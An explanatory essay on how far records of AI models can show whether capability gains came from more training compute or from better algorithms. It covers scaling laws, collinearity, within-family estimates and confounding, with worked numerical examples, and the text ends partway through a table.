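# What Causes AI Capabilities to Improve? The Limits of Trend Data

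## What does it take to show what caused a trend in AI capability?

AI models have become far more capable since 2019, as developers have built them with more computation, more data, better methods and more money. Forecasters use records of past models to estimate how capable future models will be, and many also use them to estimate how much of the progress came from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms. The causes of the trend are harder to establish than the trend itself, because the records cover only what developers built, and identifying causes requires knowing what would have happened if they had built something else.

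A typical dataset has one row for each model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, says each row needs an estimate of the computation used in training, a measure of capability, and a release date. The computation estimate is often missing because many developers do not publish it. Capability is hard to track over many years because a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) stops distinguishing between models once most of them get nearly everything right.

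### Compute and algorithms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or word fragment) of training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

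A scaling law relates the size of a training run to its result. DeepMind researchers published the best-known form in 2022 with their Chinchilla model:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, and A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. With E = 1.7, A = B = 400, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which are close to DeepMind's values, the model above has a loss of 1.7 + 0.159 + 0.274 = 2.133. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes a hundred times the compute, lowers the loss to 1.7 + 0.073 + 0.144 = 1.917 and halves the part above the floor.

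Researchers fit scaling laws by training many models with the same recipe (the architecture, optimizer and settings) and varying only model size and the amount of data. A scaling law therefore describes the causal effect of size and data, but only on loss and only for that recipe. A new recipe or better data can change every constant in the law.

Algorithmic progress, which some sources call software progress, is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether from better recipes or better data. If a certain test score takes 6×10²³ FLOP one year and 10²³ FLOP the next, algorithmic progress is sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives sixfold as its central estimate, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

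Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain in efficiency. In the example, a second-year run of 10²³ FLOP counts as 6×10²³ effective FLOP, measured against first-year methods.

The compute-equivalent gain applies the same idea to one innovation. Suppose a developer filters its training data and then needs only 10²² FLOP to reach a score that used to take 3×10²². The filter has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Epoch AI cites back-of-the-envelope estimates from 2023 by Davidson and colleagues, who looked at techniques applied after the main training run and put the gain at 5 to 30 each for most of them.

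All three quantities compare a real model with the one that older methods would have produced with more compute, but that second model usually does not exist. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-4. We cannot tell from records of released models how good it would have been with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day.

### Two long-run measures of capability

The first measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted this curve for each model:

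probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, σ is the sigmoid function (an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1), and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With natural logarithms and β = 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that the horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI spends working.

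Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability when released) had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Growth has been faster since. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's latest update found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached about a human work week for the best models. That update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

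The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index rests on the formula

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability score, its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% on average when its ECI equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the ECIs, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or compute. Any relation between ECI and compute is therefore an empirical finding.

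The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. A few rows from Epoch AI's data look like this:

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 24 February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 24 February 2023 | 109.7 | 101.7–114.1 |
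| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The table has no column for training compute, so anyone relating capability to compute has to add estimates from elsewhere. The two LLaMA models came out on the same day, so the passage of time cannot explain the 14-point difference between them. They also belong to one model family, meaning models of different sizes that share nearly the same recipe and data. Most other pairs of rows differ in date, developer, size, recipe and data all at once.

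### One trend, two explanations

Consider an invented world in which frontier capability rises by 0.6 units a year while developers use ten times as much training compute each year. The units are those of Ho and colleagues, who measured a real trend of 0.55 a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 lie 0.84 units apart in their results, so 0.6 units is roughly 14 ECI points.) Following their model, write capability as

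C = k × log₁₀(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and b is the quality of algorithms and data. If b rises by g each year, capability rises by k + g each year. The record fixes that sum at 0.6 and fixes nothing else.

In story A, all the improvement comes from compute (k = 0.6 and g = 0). In story B, compute and better methods contribute equally (k = 0.3 and g = 0.3). Algorithmic progress in story B is tenfold a year, because a year of better methods adds as much capability as a tenfold increase in compute. In the table, capability starts at zero and compute stops growing after year 3.

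| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability, story A | Capability, story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²² | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10²³ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 10²⁴ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The two explanations fit every observation equally well through year 3, but by year 6 their predictions differ by 0.9 units, more than one and a half times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

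This is a failure of identification. A causal quantity is identified if the data, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value given an unlimited sample. Statistical precision is how closely a limited sample can estimate an identified quantity. With a thousand more models on the same path, we could estimate the 0.6 more precisely, but k and g would be as uncertain as before. A single model off the path, trained with year-3 methods and year-2 compute, would show which story is true, because its capability would be 1.2 under story A and 1.5 under story B.

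METR's time horizon trend has been measured fairly precisely, but that doesn't show what caused it. Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, release date is the only explanatory variable in METR's regression, and the passing of time does not by itself improve a model.

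Some identification failures are harmless. Ho and colleagues note that in the benchmark formula, doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. They fix this by setting one benchmark's slope to 1 and its difficulty to 0, a convention that only sets the units. But no convention can settle whether story A or story B is right, because k is a fact about what compute does.

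In practice, the inputs do not rise exactly together, so the data contain some information about k. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues assume that compute affects all models as it does within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. They estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The total rise is 0.55 units a year, so algorithms could account for anywhere from less than a fifth of the trend to about nine tenths of it.

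### Records and experiments

Records of models that developers chose to build are observational data, because the researcher didn't vary any of the inputs. In a controlled experiment, the researcher varies one input and holds the others fixed, which produces cases that the records lack because developers didn't choose them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a recent example, randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the assignment was random, abler participants were not systematically more likely to get the better model.

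The result is causal, but it covers only one engineering task in a pilot study. The speed-up of a whole company's research could be much smaller or larger. Experiments on training are also limited in scale, since few people can afford to repeat a frontier training run to change one thing.

### Which forecasts need a cause

A forecaster who only extends a trend doesn't need to know what caused it. If compute in the invented world keeps growing tenfold a year and methods keep improving as before, capability in year 4 is 2.4 under both explanations. But the forecast does depend on the mix of inputs continuing to grow as it did.

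That condition can fail without warning. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon AI models would reach by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She chose a median of 24 hours, because growth might recently have sped up, and an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the best models had reached about a work week, near her 80th percentile, though on a newer set of tasks. The hard part of her forecast was deciding which growth rate would last, which depends partly on why growth had sped up. If the cause was a one-off gain from a new technique, the speedup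 would end once developers had used up that gain, whereas a lasting change in how they do research might sustain it.

Other forecasts are about what happens when the mix changes, and these require a causal claim. The change could be a slowdown in compute growth, as in the table, or a new regulation. If a government barred training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP from year 3 onwards, capability would stop rising under story A. Under story B, it would keep rising by 0.3 units a year, and after one year a developer could match the best year-3 model with a tenth of the permitted compute.

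Predicting the effect of automated research also requires knowing how much faster b would rise if AI systems multiplied the research effort behind it, a quantity that appears in neither story. This is already a practical question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3), and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. The doubling describes a trend, though public models alone do not establish it. As Mowshowitz notes, they also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace, and only the company's internal models rule that out. The attribution to AI research is a causal claim, and outsiders have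 even less evidence for judging it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Five causal claims

Forecasts of AI progress lean on five causal claims in particular.

1. Compute drives the frontier. On this view each new frontier model beats the last mainly because its developer trained it with more compute, and with compute held fixed most of the gain would have disappeared. Story A is the extreme version.

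2. Algorithms improve at a steady rate that does not depend on compute. Anyone who quotes a single figure for algorithmic progress and applies it to training runs of every size relies on this. Epoch AI's newsletter essay on the subject offers a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues assume that the rate is the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test it.

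3. Progress would slow if compute growth slowed. This may look like a consequence of the first claim, but it also depends on how algorithmic progress would respond. Developers short of compute might work harder on efficiency and soften the slowdown. If they need large training runs to find or exploit better methods, the slowdown would be worse.

4. Reasoning models caused an acceleration. These are models that developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and the first came out in September 2024. Since then the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without such training, according to Epoch AI. The causal claim concerns a frontier nobody observed, the one that developers would have reached had they spent the same money and talent on something else.

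5. More research effort yields proportionate algorithmic progress. Economists' models of AI research express this through a number r, the returns to research: doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. Proportionate progress means r = 1. Above 1, in the usual models, AI systems that take over research could improve themselves at an accelerating pace; below 1, the feedback fizzles out. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and Epoch AI warns that they may credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs.

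## Can the effects of compute and algorithms be separated when both grow every year?

The two effects can be partly separated, but only because developers do not all increase compute at the same pace. Unlike the models in stories A and B, real models scatter around the compute trend. Some use far more compute than others from the same month, and comparing them gives some idea of the effect of compute alone.

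To see how much, write a model's capability as

capability = k × ln(compute) + g × year + error

The logarithm is now the natural one, so k is the gain from multiplying compute by about 2.7 (multiply k by 2.3 to get the gain from a tenfold increase). As before, g is the yearly gain from better algorithms and data with compute held fixed. The error covers everything else, including noise in the benchmark scores. Now suppose that ln(compute) grows by m a year on average, and let u be the amount by which a particular model lies above or below that trend:

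ln(compute) = constant + m × year + u

Putting this into the equation for capability gives

capability = constant + (km + g) × year + k × u + error

The trend in capabilities over time gives only the sum km + g, where k is the effect of compute, m is the yearly growth in compute, and g is the yearly gain from algorithms. The only other term containing k is k × u, where u is how far a model's compute is above or below the trend for its date. So the only evidence that separates k from g is whether models with more compute than usual for their date were also more capable than usual. If every model sits exactly on the compute trend, u is always zero, and a higher k with a lower g fits the data just as well.

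### The cost in precision

When explanatory variables move this closely together, statisticians speak of collinearity. Its cost has a standard formula:

variance of the estimate of k = σ² / [n × V × (1 − r²)]

Here σ² is the variance of the errors, n is the number of models, V is the variance of ln(compute), and r is the correlation between ln(compute) and release date. The factor 1/(1 − r²), called the variance inflation factor, equals 1 if compute and date are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95 it is about 10.3, so the standard error is 3.2 times as large and a researcher needs about ten times as many models for the same precision. At 0.99 the factor is about 50.

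Suppose an invented sample has 50 models spread evenly over five years, with k = 0.17, g = 0.31 and m = 1.75 (nearly sixfold growth in compute each year). The correlation between log compute and release date is 0.95, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 capability units. This sample determines km + g, which is 0.61, to within about 0.03 at 95% confidence. The margin is 0.05 for k and 0.09 for g, and the two estimates are nearly always off in opposite directions.

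The error is larger in the number that forecasters usually quote, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. A year of better methods adds g, and the rate is the factor by which compute would have to grow to add as much, which is exp(g/k). With the true values it is about sixfold. With estimates of k = 0.12 and g = 0.40 it is 28-fold, and with k = 0.22 and g = 0.22 it is a bit under threefold. A sample that measures total progress to within 5% can therefore leave the rate of algorithmic progress uncertain by a factor of ten.

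### Unrelated series that look related

Trends can also make two unrelated series appear strongly related. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated pairs of independent random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. A standard test at the 5% level should have found a relationship in about 5 pairs out of 100, but it found one in roughly three quarters of them. With five irrelevant random walks as explanatory variables, the test found a relationship 96% of the time, and the regression "explained" 59% of the variation on average.

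This happens because a random walk drifts in one direction for long stretches, so 50 successive values hold much less independent information than the test assumes. When Granger and Newbold repeated the exercise with period-to-period changes, the false positive rate fell to 8% for a single explanatory series. They recommended fitting a model to both levels and changes, then interpreting the results together.

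Scaling experiments show compute's effect on loss directly, so a time series isn't needed to establish that compute matters. But a close fit between compute and capability over the years is weak evidence of how much compute matters, because any two steadily rising series would fit closely. Another approach is to compare changes, checking whether capability rose unusually fast in the years when compute did. The record is probably too short for that, with only a decade or so of deep learning at scale and few clear changes of pace.

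### The first large estimate for language models

The best-known attempt to separate the two causes is that of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and 231 of the models had all the information they needed. To measure progress they extended the Chinchilla scaling law so that its terms shrink over time:

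L = (A/Nᵃ) × exp(−p × year) + (B/Dᵇ) × exp(−q × year)

The new constants p and q measure how quickly better methods reduce the need for parameters and for data. (The constant E is missing because the data were too noisy to estimate it; including it made little difference to the result.)

With the fitted values a = 0.068 and p = 0.004, better methods take (0.068/0.004) × ln 2 = 11.8 years to lower the loss as much as doubling the parameters would. With b = 0.040 and q = 0.036, they take only 0.77 years to match the effect of doubling the data. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every 1/(1/11.8 + 1/0.77) = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the model many times on resampled data and report a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold reduction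 in compute per year, with a range from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

The resampling also exposed a problem like the one described above, this time in separating two kinds of algorithmic progress. Neither p nor q differed clearly from zero, and samples that gave a high p gave a low q, but the two together were positive in about 95% of cases. The total was fairly stable even though its parts were not. According to Epoch AI, small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the progress from data to parameters without much effect on the total.

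The choice of equation was another source of uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 specifications, combining 15 equations with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. They compared the specifications by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred specification explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out results. Equations with no term for algorithmic progress had prediction errors at least 30% larger, which is decent evidence that something other than scale was improving.

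Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to how much each input contributed, though, because when inputs are collinear, models that divide the credit quite differently make almost the same predictions. Pooling the ten specifications that predicted best gave a halving time of 7.8 months but widened the interval to 1.5–17.6 months.

### From a yearly rate to shares of progress

Small differences in the rate of algorithmic progress produce very large differences in the total gain over a decade. Ho and colleagues extrapolated from their results that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were worth about 22,000 times more compute. That requires the compute needed for a given performance to halve about every seven and a half months for nine years. At their preferred halving time of 8.4 months, the gain would be about 7,400-fold. It would be 190-fold at 14.3 months and 17-million-fold at 4.5 months,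 the two ends of the interval.

They are cautious about their 22,000-fold figure. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and some innovations that help large models may do little for small ones. They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute, and physical compute accounts for a little under two thirds of that rise on a logarithmic scale.

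Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for sharing out a joint gain, to divide the improvement in performance itself between compute and algorithms. They needed such a method because the benefit of better algorithms depends on how much compute a developer already has. Suppose perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, falls from 100 to 30 when a developer adopts both new algorithms and more compute. More compute alone would bring it to 40, and new algorithms alone to 70. If compute comes first, it accounts for 60 points and algorithms for the remaining 10. If algorithms come first, they account for 30 and compute for 40. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, so compute gets 50 of the 70 points (71%) and algorithms get 20 (29%).

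Ho and colleagues applied the method to their fitted equation and attributed 60–95% of the gains to compute and 5–40% to algorithms, depending on which two models they compared. Algorithms accounted for 41% of the gains between a recurrent neural network from 2012 and an improved one from 2016, but 7% between an early transformer from 2018 (the architecture that nearly all language models now use) and GPT-3. The researchers think the decline more likely reflects faster growth in compute than slower innovation, because a Shapley share depends on how much each input changed as well as on how much it matters.

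There are two reasons not to rely on these shares. First, a Shapley value divides the improvement that a fitted equation predicts, so it cannot correct errors in that equation. In the invented world, it would attribute all of the improvement to compute under story A and half under story B, but it would not show which story is true. Second, some gains have no natural division between compute and algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute (with an interval of 3.3 to 46), but say this may be too low if the transformer also made large amounts of compute easier to use. In that case, part of the improvement attributed to compute would not have happened without the transformer.

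Ho and colleagues list collinearity as a limitation: developers introduced better algorithms and larger scale at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, likewise states in the caption to a plot of the 231 models that it is unclear how far scale or efficiency drove the better results.

Later estimates are even less certain. In the version Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, the preferred specification gave a halving time of 6.1 months, and all the specifications together gave 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The published abstract rounds this to about 8 months, with a range of 2 to 22, or between 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI lists the result as threefold a year with that wider interval, and attributes the widening to updated data. Over nine years,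 1.5-fold a year compounds to about 40-fold, and 64-fold a year to more than 10¹⁶. Ho and colleagues say they doubt the fast end, which does seem implausible.

### Estimating the effect of compute within a model family

A year later, in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, a different team led by Anson Ho tried to avoid this problem by estimating k within three LLaMA families of four models each. Within a family, compute varies a lot while release date and methods hardly vary, so the slope of capability against ln(compute) gives an estimate of k that does not depend on the shared trend. The team then subtracted k × ln(compute) from the capability of each frontier model. The remainder measures the quality of the model's algorithms and data, and the yearly rise in that remainder is g.

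Each family gives a different answer:

| Family | k | g per year | km (own calculation) | km + g (own calculation) | Algorithmic progress per year, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.315 | 0.615 | 5× (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.350 | 0.610 | 4× (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.210 | 0.610 | 20× (7–50) |

The two columns of our own calculations use m = 1.75, or compute growth by a factor of about 5.8 a year, because this rate makes the three rows most nearly consistent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites somewhat slower growth for notable models, a factor of 4.1 a year, but at that rate the totals would still be close together, between 0.54 and 0.57.

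The three families give the same total progress but different splits between compute and algorithms. Algorithms account for 43% of the total using the slope from LLaMA 2, 49% using LLaMA and 66% using LLaMA 3.1. The totals match by construction, so the match is not evidence that the method works. The trend left after subtracting k × ln(compute) has to equal the total trend minus km, so a lower k always produces a higher g. Only k adds new information, and it varies by a factor of 1.7 between families from a single developer.

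The yearly rate magnifies that disagreement, because k is also the denominator in exp(g/k). Even rounding changes the result. The rounded values of k and g in the table for LLaMA 3.1 give 28-fold, while Ho and colleagues report 20-fold from the unrounded values.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do the same accounting with METR's time horizon instead of a capability index. They estimate the percentage by which the horizon grows when compute grows by 1% and algorithms stay the same. They divide the growth of the horizon by that figure to get the growth of effective compute, then subtract the growth of actual compute to get algorithmic progress. The result still depends on one figure that is hard to measure, as it does with a capability index. Epoch AI gives their estimate of algorithmic progress as threefold a year, with an interval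 from twofold to 40-fold.

Ho and colleagues got very different estimates when they tried other methods on their own data. When they ignored families and fitted one line through every model with a compute estimate, they got k = 0.22 and algorithmic progress of about 2.7-fold a year at the capability frontier. They expect this k to be too high because models with more compute also tend to be newer, so the slope includes some of the effect of better algorithms. When they ran a regression on compute and date together, like the equation at the start, they got about 20-fold a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. The interval is not especially wide because the full sample includes many small recent models, so compute is less correlated with date than it is at the frontier. But those small models often differ from the large ones in much more than compute.

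They also looked for later models trained with about the same compute as an earlier frontier model, which gives g without needing k. The median gain was about 0.4 units a year, but the estimates ran from 0.1 to 1.6, each based on 3 to 10 models. When they instead looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute, the estimates ran from twofold to 400-fold a year. Individual pairs can give absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute, which would imply 5¹²-fold progress a year.

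### Does a family hold everything but compute fixed?

Comparing related models of different sizes mostly separates the effects of compute and algorithms, and does so much better than comparing unrelated models. However, no researcher assigned the sizes, and several things can still vary or go wrong.

One is the mix of parameters and data. A developer can increase compute by adding parameters, data or both, and a family may use only one of these routes. Under the scaling law with the constants from the previous section, a tenfold increase in compute from a starting point of 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.086 if only parameters grow, and by 0.127 if parameters and data grow by the same factor. Results from a family whose models all train on the same text would therefore understate the effect of a balanced increase. From a starting point of 8 billion parameters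 and 15 trillion tokens, they would overstate it, because the loss falls by 0.093 with parameters alone and by 0.078 with a balanced increase. So k depends partly on how the developer divided the compute between parameters and data.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is a more serious worry. The usual compute figure for the small model leaves out the compute used for the larger one. Distilled models therefore perform better than their counted compute would predict, which flattens the slope within the family and makes algorithmic progress look faster. Ho and colleagues find the low k for LLaMA 3.1 suspicious, but as far as they know Meta did not distil its smaller models, so they had no strong reason to leave the family out. When they allowed distilled models into the analysis, they could add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which gave k = 0.15 and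 about eightfold progress a year. That value of k comes from a developer other than Meta and falls within the range of the LLaMA families.

The slopes are also noisy, because each comes from four models whose capabilities are themselves estimates. In the Epoch AI scores listed in the previous section, the 90% intervals for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-65B overlap, although the larger model has about nine times as many parameters. The intervals in the table reflect only how steadily algorithmic quality rose over time and assume that each family's k is exact, so the true uncertainty for each row must be larger, perhaps much larger.

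Even a perfect estimate of k for LLaMA might not apply to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose training recipes and data differ from Meta's. There is no direct evidence that it does, and some innovations may change k.

### Comparing many models from the same period

With a larger sample, researchers can replace the family comparison with a looser one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It divides the releases into three periods and gives each period and each major developer its own constant in the regression. The estimated effect of compute then comes from differences between models of the same period, after allowing for the developer's average efficiency. The sample has plenty of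 variation in compute, with models at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th.

They found that ten times more compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Between the first period and the last, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as increasing compute 7.5-fold. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year, near the low end of the estimates from model families. The equivalent increase was 11-fold on a mathematics benchmark, so the estimate also depends on the test.

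Mertens and colleagues also report Shapley shares, but theirs divide up the differences in scores between models rather than the improvement from an old model to a new one. Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among the major developers. Shared algorithmic progress explains only 3–10%, depending on the sample. Algorithmic progress can be important and still have a small share here, because the sample covers only two and a half years, which limits how much methods could improve, while compute differs more than a thousandfold between large and small models.

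Comparing frontier models over time, they attribute 77% of the best model's performance to compute in the first period and 88% in the last. A rough check gives a similar result. Compute for the top model rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, while shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5, so compute accounts for about four fifths of the combined increase on a logarithmic scale. These shares are well above the roughly one third to just over one half implied by the LLaMA slopes, although the two studies use different tests and cover different years.

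The larger sample makes the estimates more precise, but the controls are weaker. Each period lasts at least nine months, so later models within it can still have both more compute and better methods. Models from the same developer also differ greatly in efficiency. After accounting for period, developer and compute, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match those at the 90th. Their estimate of compute's effect is right only if these remaining differences in efficiency are unrelated to how much compute the developer chose to use.

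## What if developers choose compute according to how good their methods are?

Comparing models with more and less compute than usual for their date isolates the effect of compute only if the models are otherwise alike. They probably aren't, because developers test new methods on small models and see how well they work before deciding how much compute to use for the full run. The quality of the methods is then a confounder, because it affects both the compute and the capability of the finished model. Economists would call compute endogenous here for the same reason.

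Better methods could be correlated with more compute or with less. A team with a strong record finds it easier to raise money and to win a large share of its company's chips, and developers naturally scale up recipes that do well in small tests. But a developer with better methods needs less compute to reach a given level of capability, and a developer short of chips has more reason to work on efficiency.

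If developers with better methods use more compute, models above the compute trend are more capable because of both the extra compute and the better methods. A regression without data on methods attributes both gains to compute, so it overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If developers with better methods use less compute, the errors are reversed.

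### A formula for the error

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out how this affects Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for language models. Their equation assumes that methods improve at a steady rate over time, which, taken literally, means that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill points out that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than academic researchers.

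Whitfill therefore adds a term w for how far a developer's methods lie above or below the average for their date. To keep the algebra short, the note treats data as the only scarce input and ignores the floor on the loss. Taking logarithms then gives

ln L = ln B − b × ln D − q × year − b × w

As before, L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, b sets how fast the loss falls as data grow, and q sets how fast it falls as methods improve. The unit of w is log data, so w = 0.69 means a developer's methods make each token worth two. The rate of algorithmic progress is q/b.

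The regression by Ho and colleagues leaves w out. Let c be the covariance between ln D and w, which is positive if developers with better methods use more data. Let v be the variance of ln D around its time trend, and m the yearly growth of ln D. With an unlimited sample, the regression would give

estimate of b = b × (1 + c/v)

estimate of q = q − b × m × c/v

The first line is the confounding itself. The second follows because the trend over time fixes the sum b × m + q, just as it fixed km + g in the previous section, so an estimate of b that is too high requires an estimate of q that is too low. Both errors push q/b in the same direction:

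error in q/b = −(q/b + m) × c / (v + c)

Whitfill proves that this error has the opposite sign to c if datasets have grown, more data helps, methods have improved, and c is greater than −v. The last condition keeps the estimate of b positive.

Whitfill can only guess at the sign of c. The developers with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, since good data engineering goes with technical skill in general. But suppose Anthropic and xAI are competing to release the best model, and Anthropic's methods are good enough to win with a modest dataset. If Anthropic only wants to lead, it has no reason to use more data.

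The problem is confounding, although Whitfill calls it selection bias. It would remain even if the dataset included every model ever trained.

### How large the error could be

Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected. Whitfill set true progress at 45% a year. (This is a continuous rate, so the data needed for a given loss fall by a factor of about 1.6 each year.) Each model's methods deviated randomly from the trend, and Whitfill varied the correlation between those deviations and dataset size, running 1,000 simulations for each value. The regression gave progress of 16.5% a year at a correlation of +0.5 and 93% a year at −0.5.

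The second figure is close to the 90% a year that Ho and colleagues' fitted values imply for data (0.036/0.040). So in this simplified setting, their result is about as consistent with progress of 90% a year and no confounding as with half that rate and a moderately negative correlation. The simulation doesn't show that such a correlation exists. The size of the error also depends on how widely methods vary between developers. Whitfill had to assume a value for this, and warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

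The error is larger for negative correlations because c also appears in the denominator, v + c, which shrinks when c is negative. Collinearity also makes confounding worse through the denominator, because v is the same V × (1 − r²) that determined the precision of the estimates in the previous section. When inputs follow the calendar closely, v is small, and even a weak link between compute and methods is large relative to v.

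The invented sample from the previous section gives an idea of the numbers. There, k = 0.17, g = 0.31 and m = 1.75, and true algorithmic progress is about sixfold a year. Suppose that developers' methods typically lie a factor of two above or below the average for their date, measured in equivalent compute. Suppose also that this quality has a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3 with how far a model's compute lies above its trend. The formula then gives these estimates:

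| Correlation of log compute with release date | Estimated yearly progress if better methods go with more compute | Estimated yearly progress if better methods go with less compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.7× | 13× |
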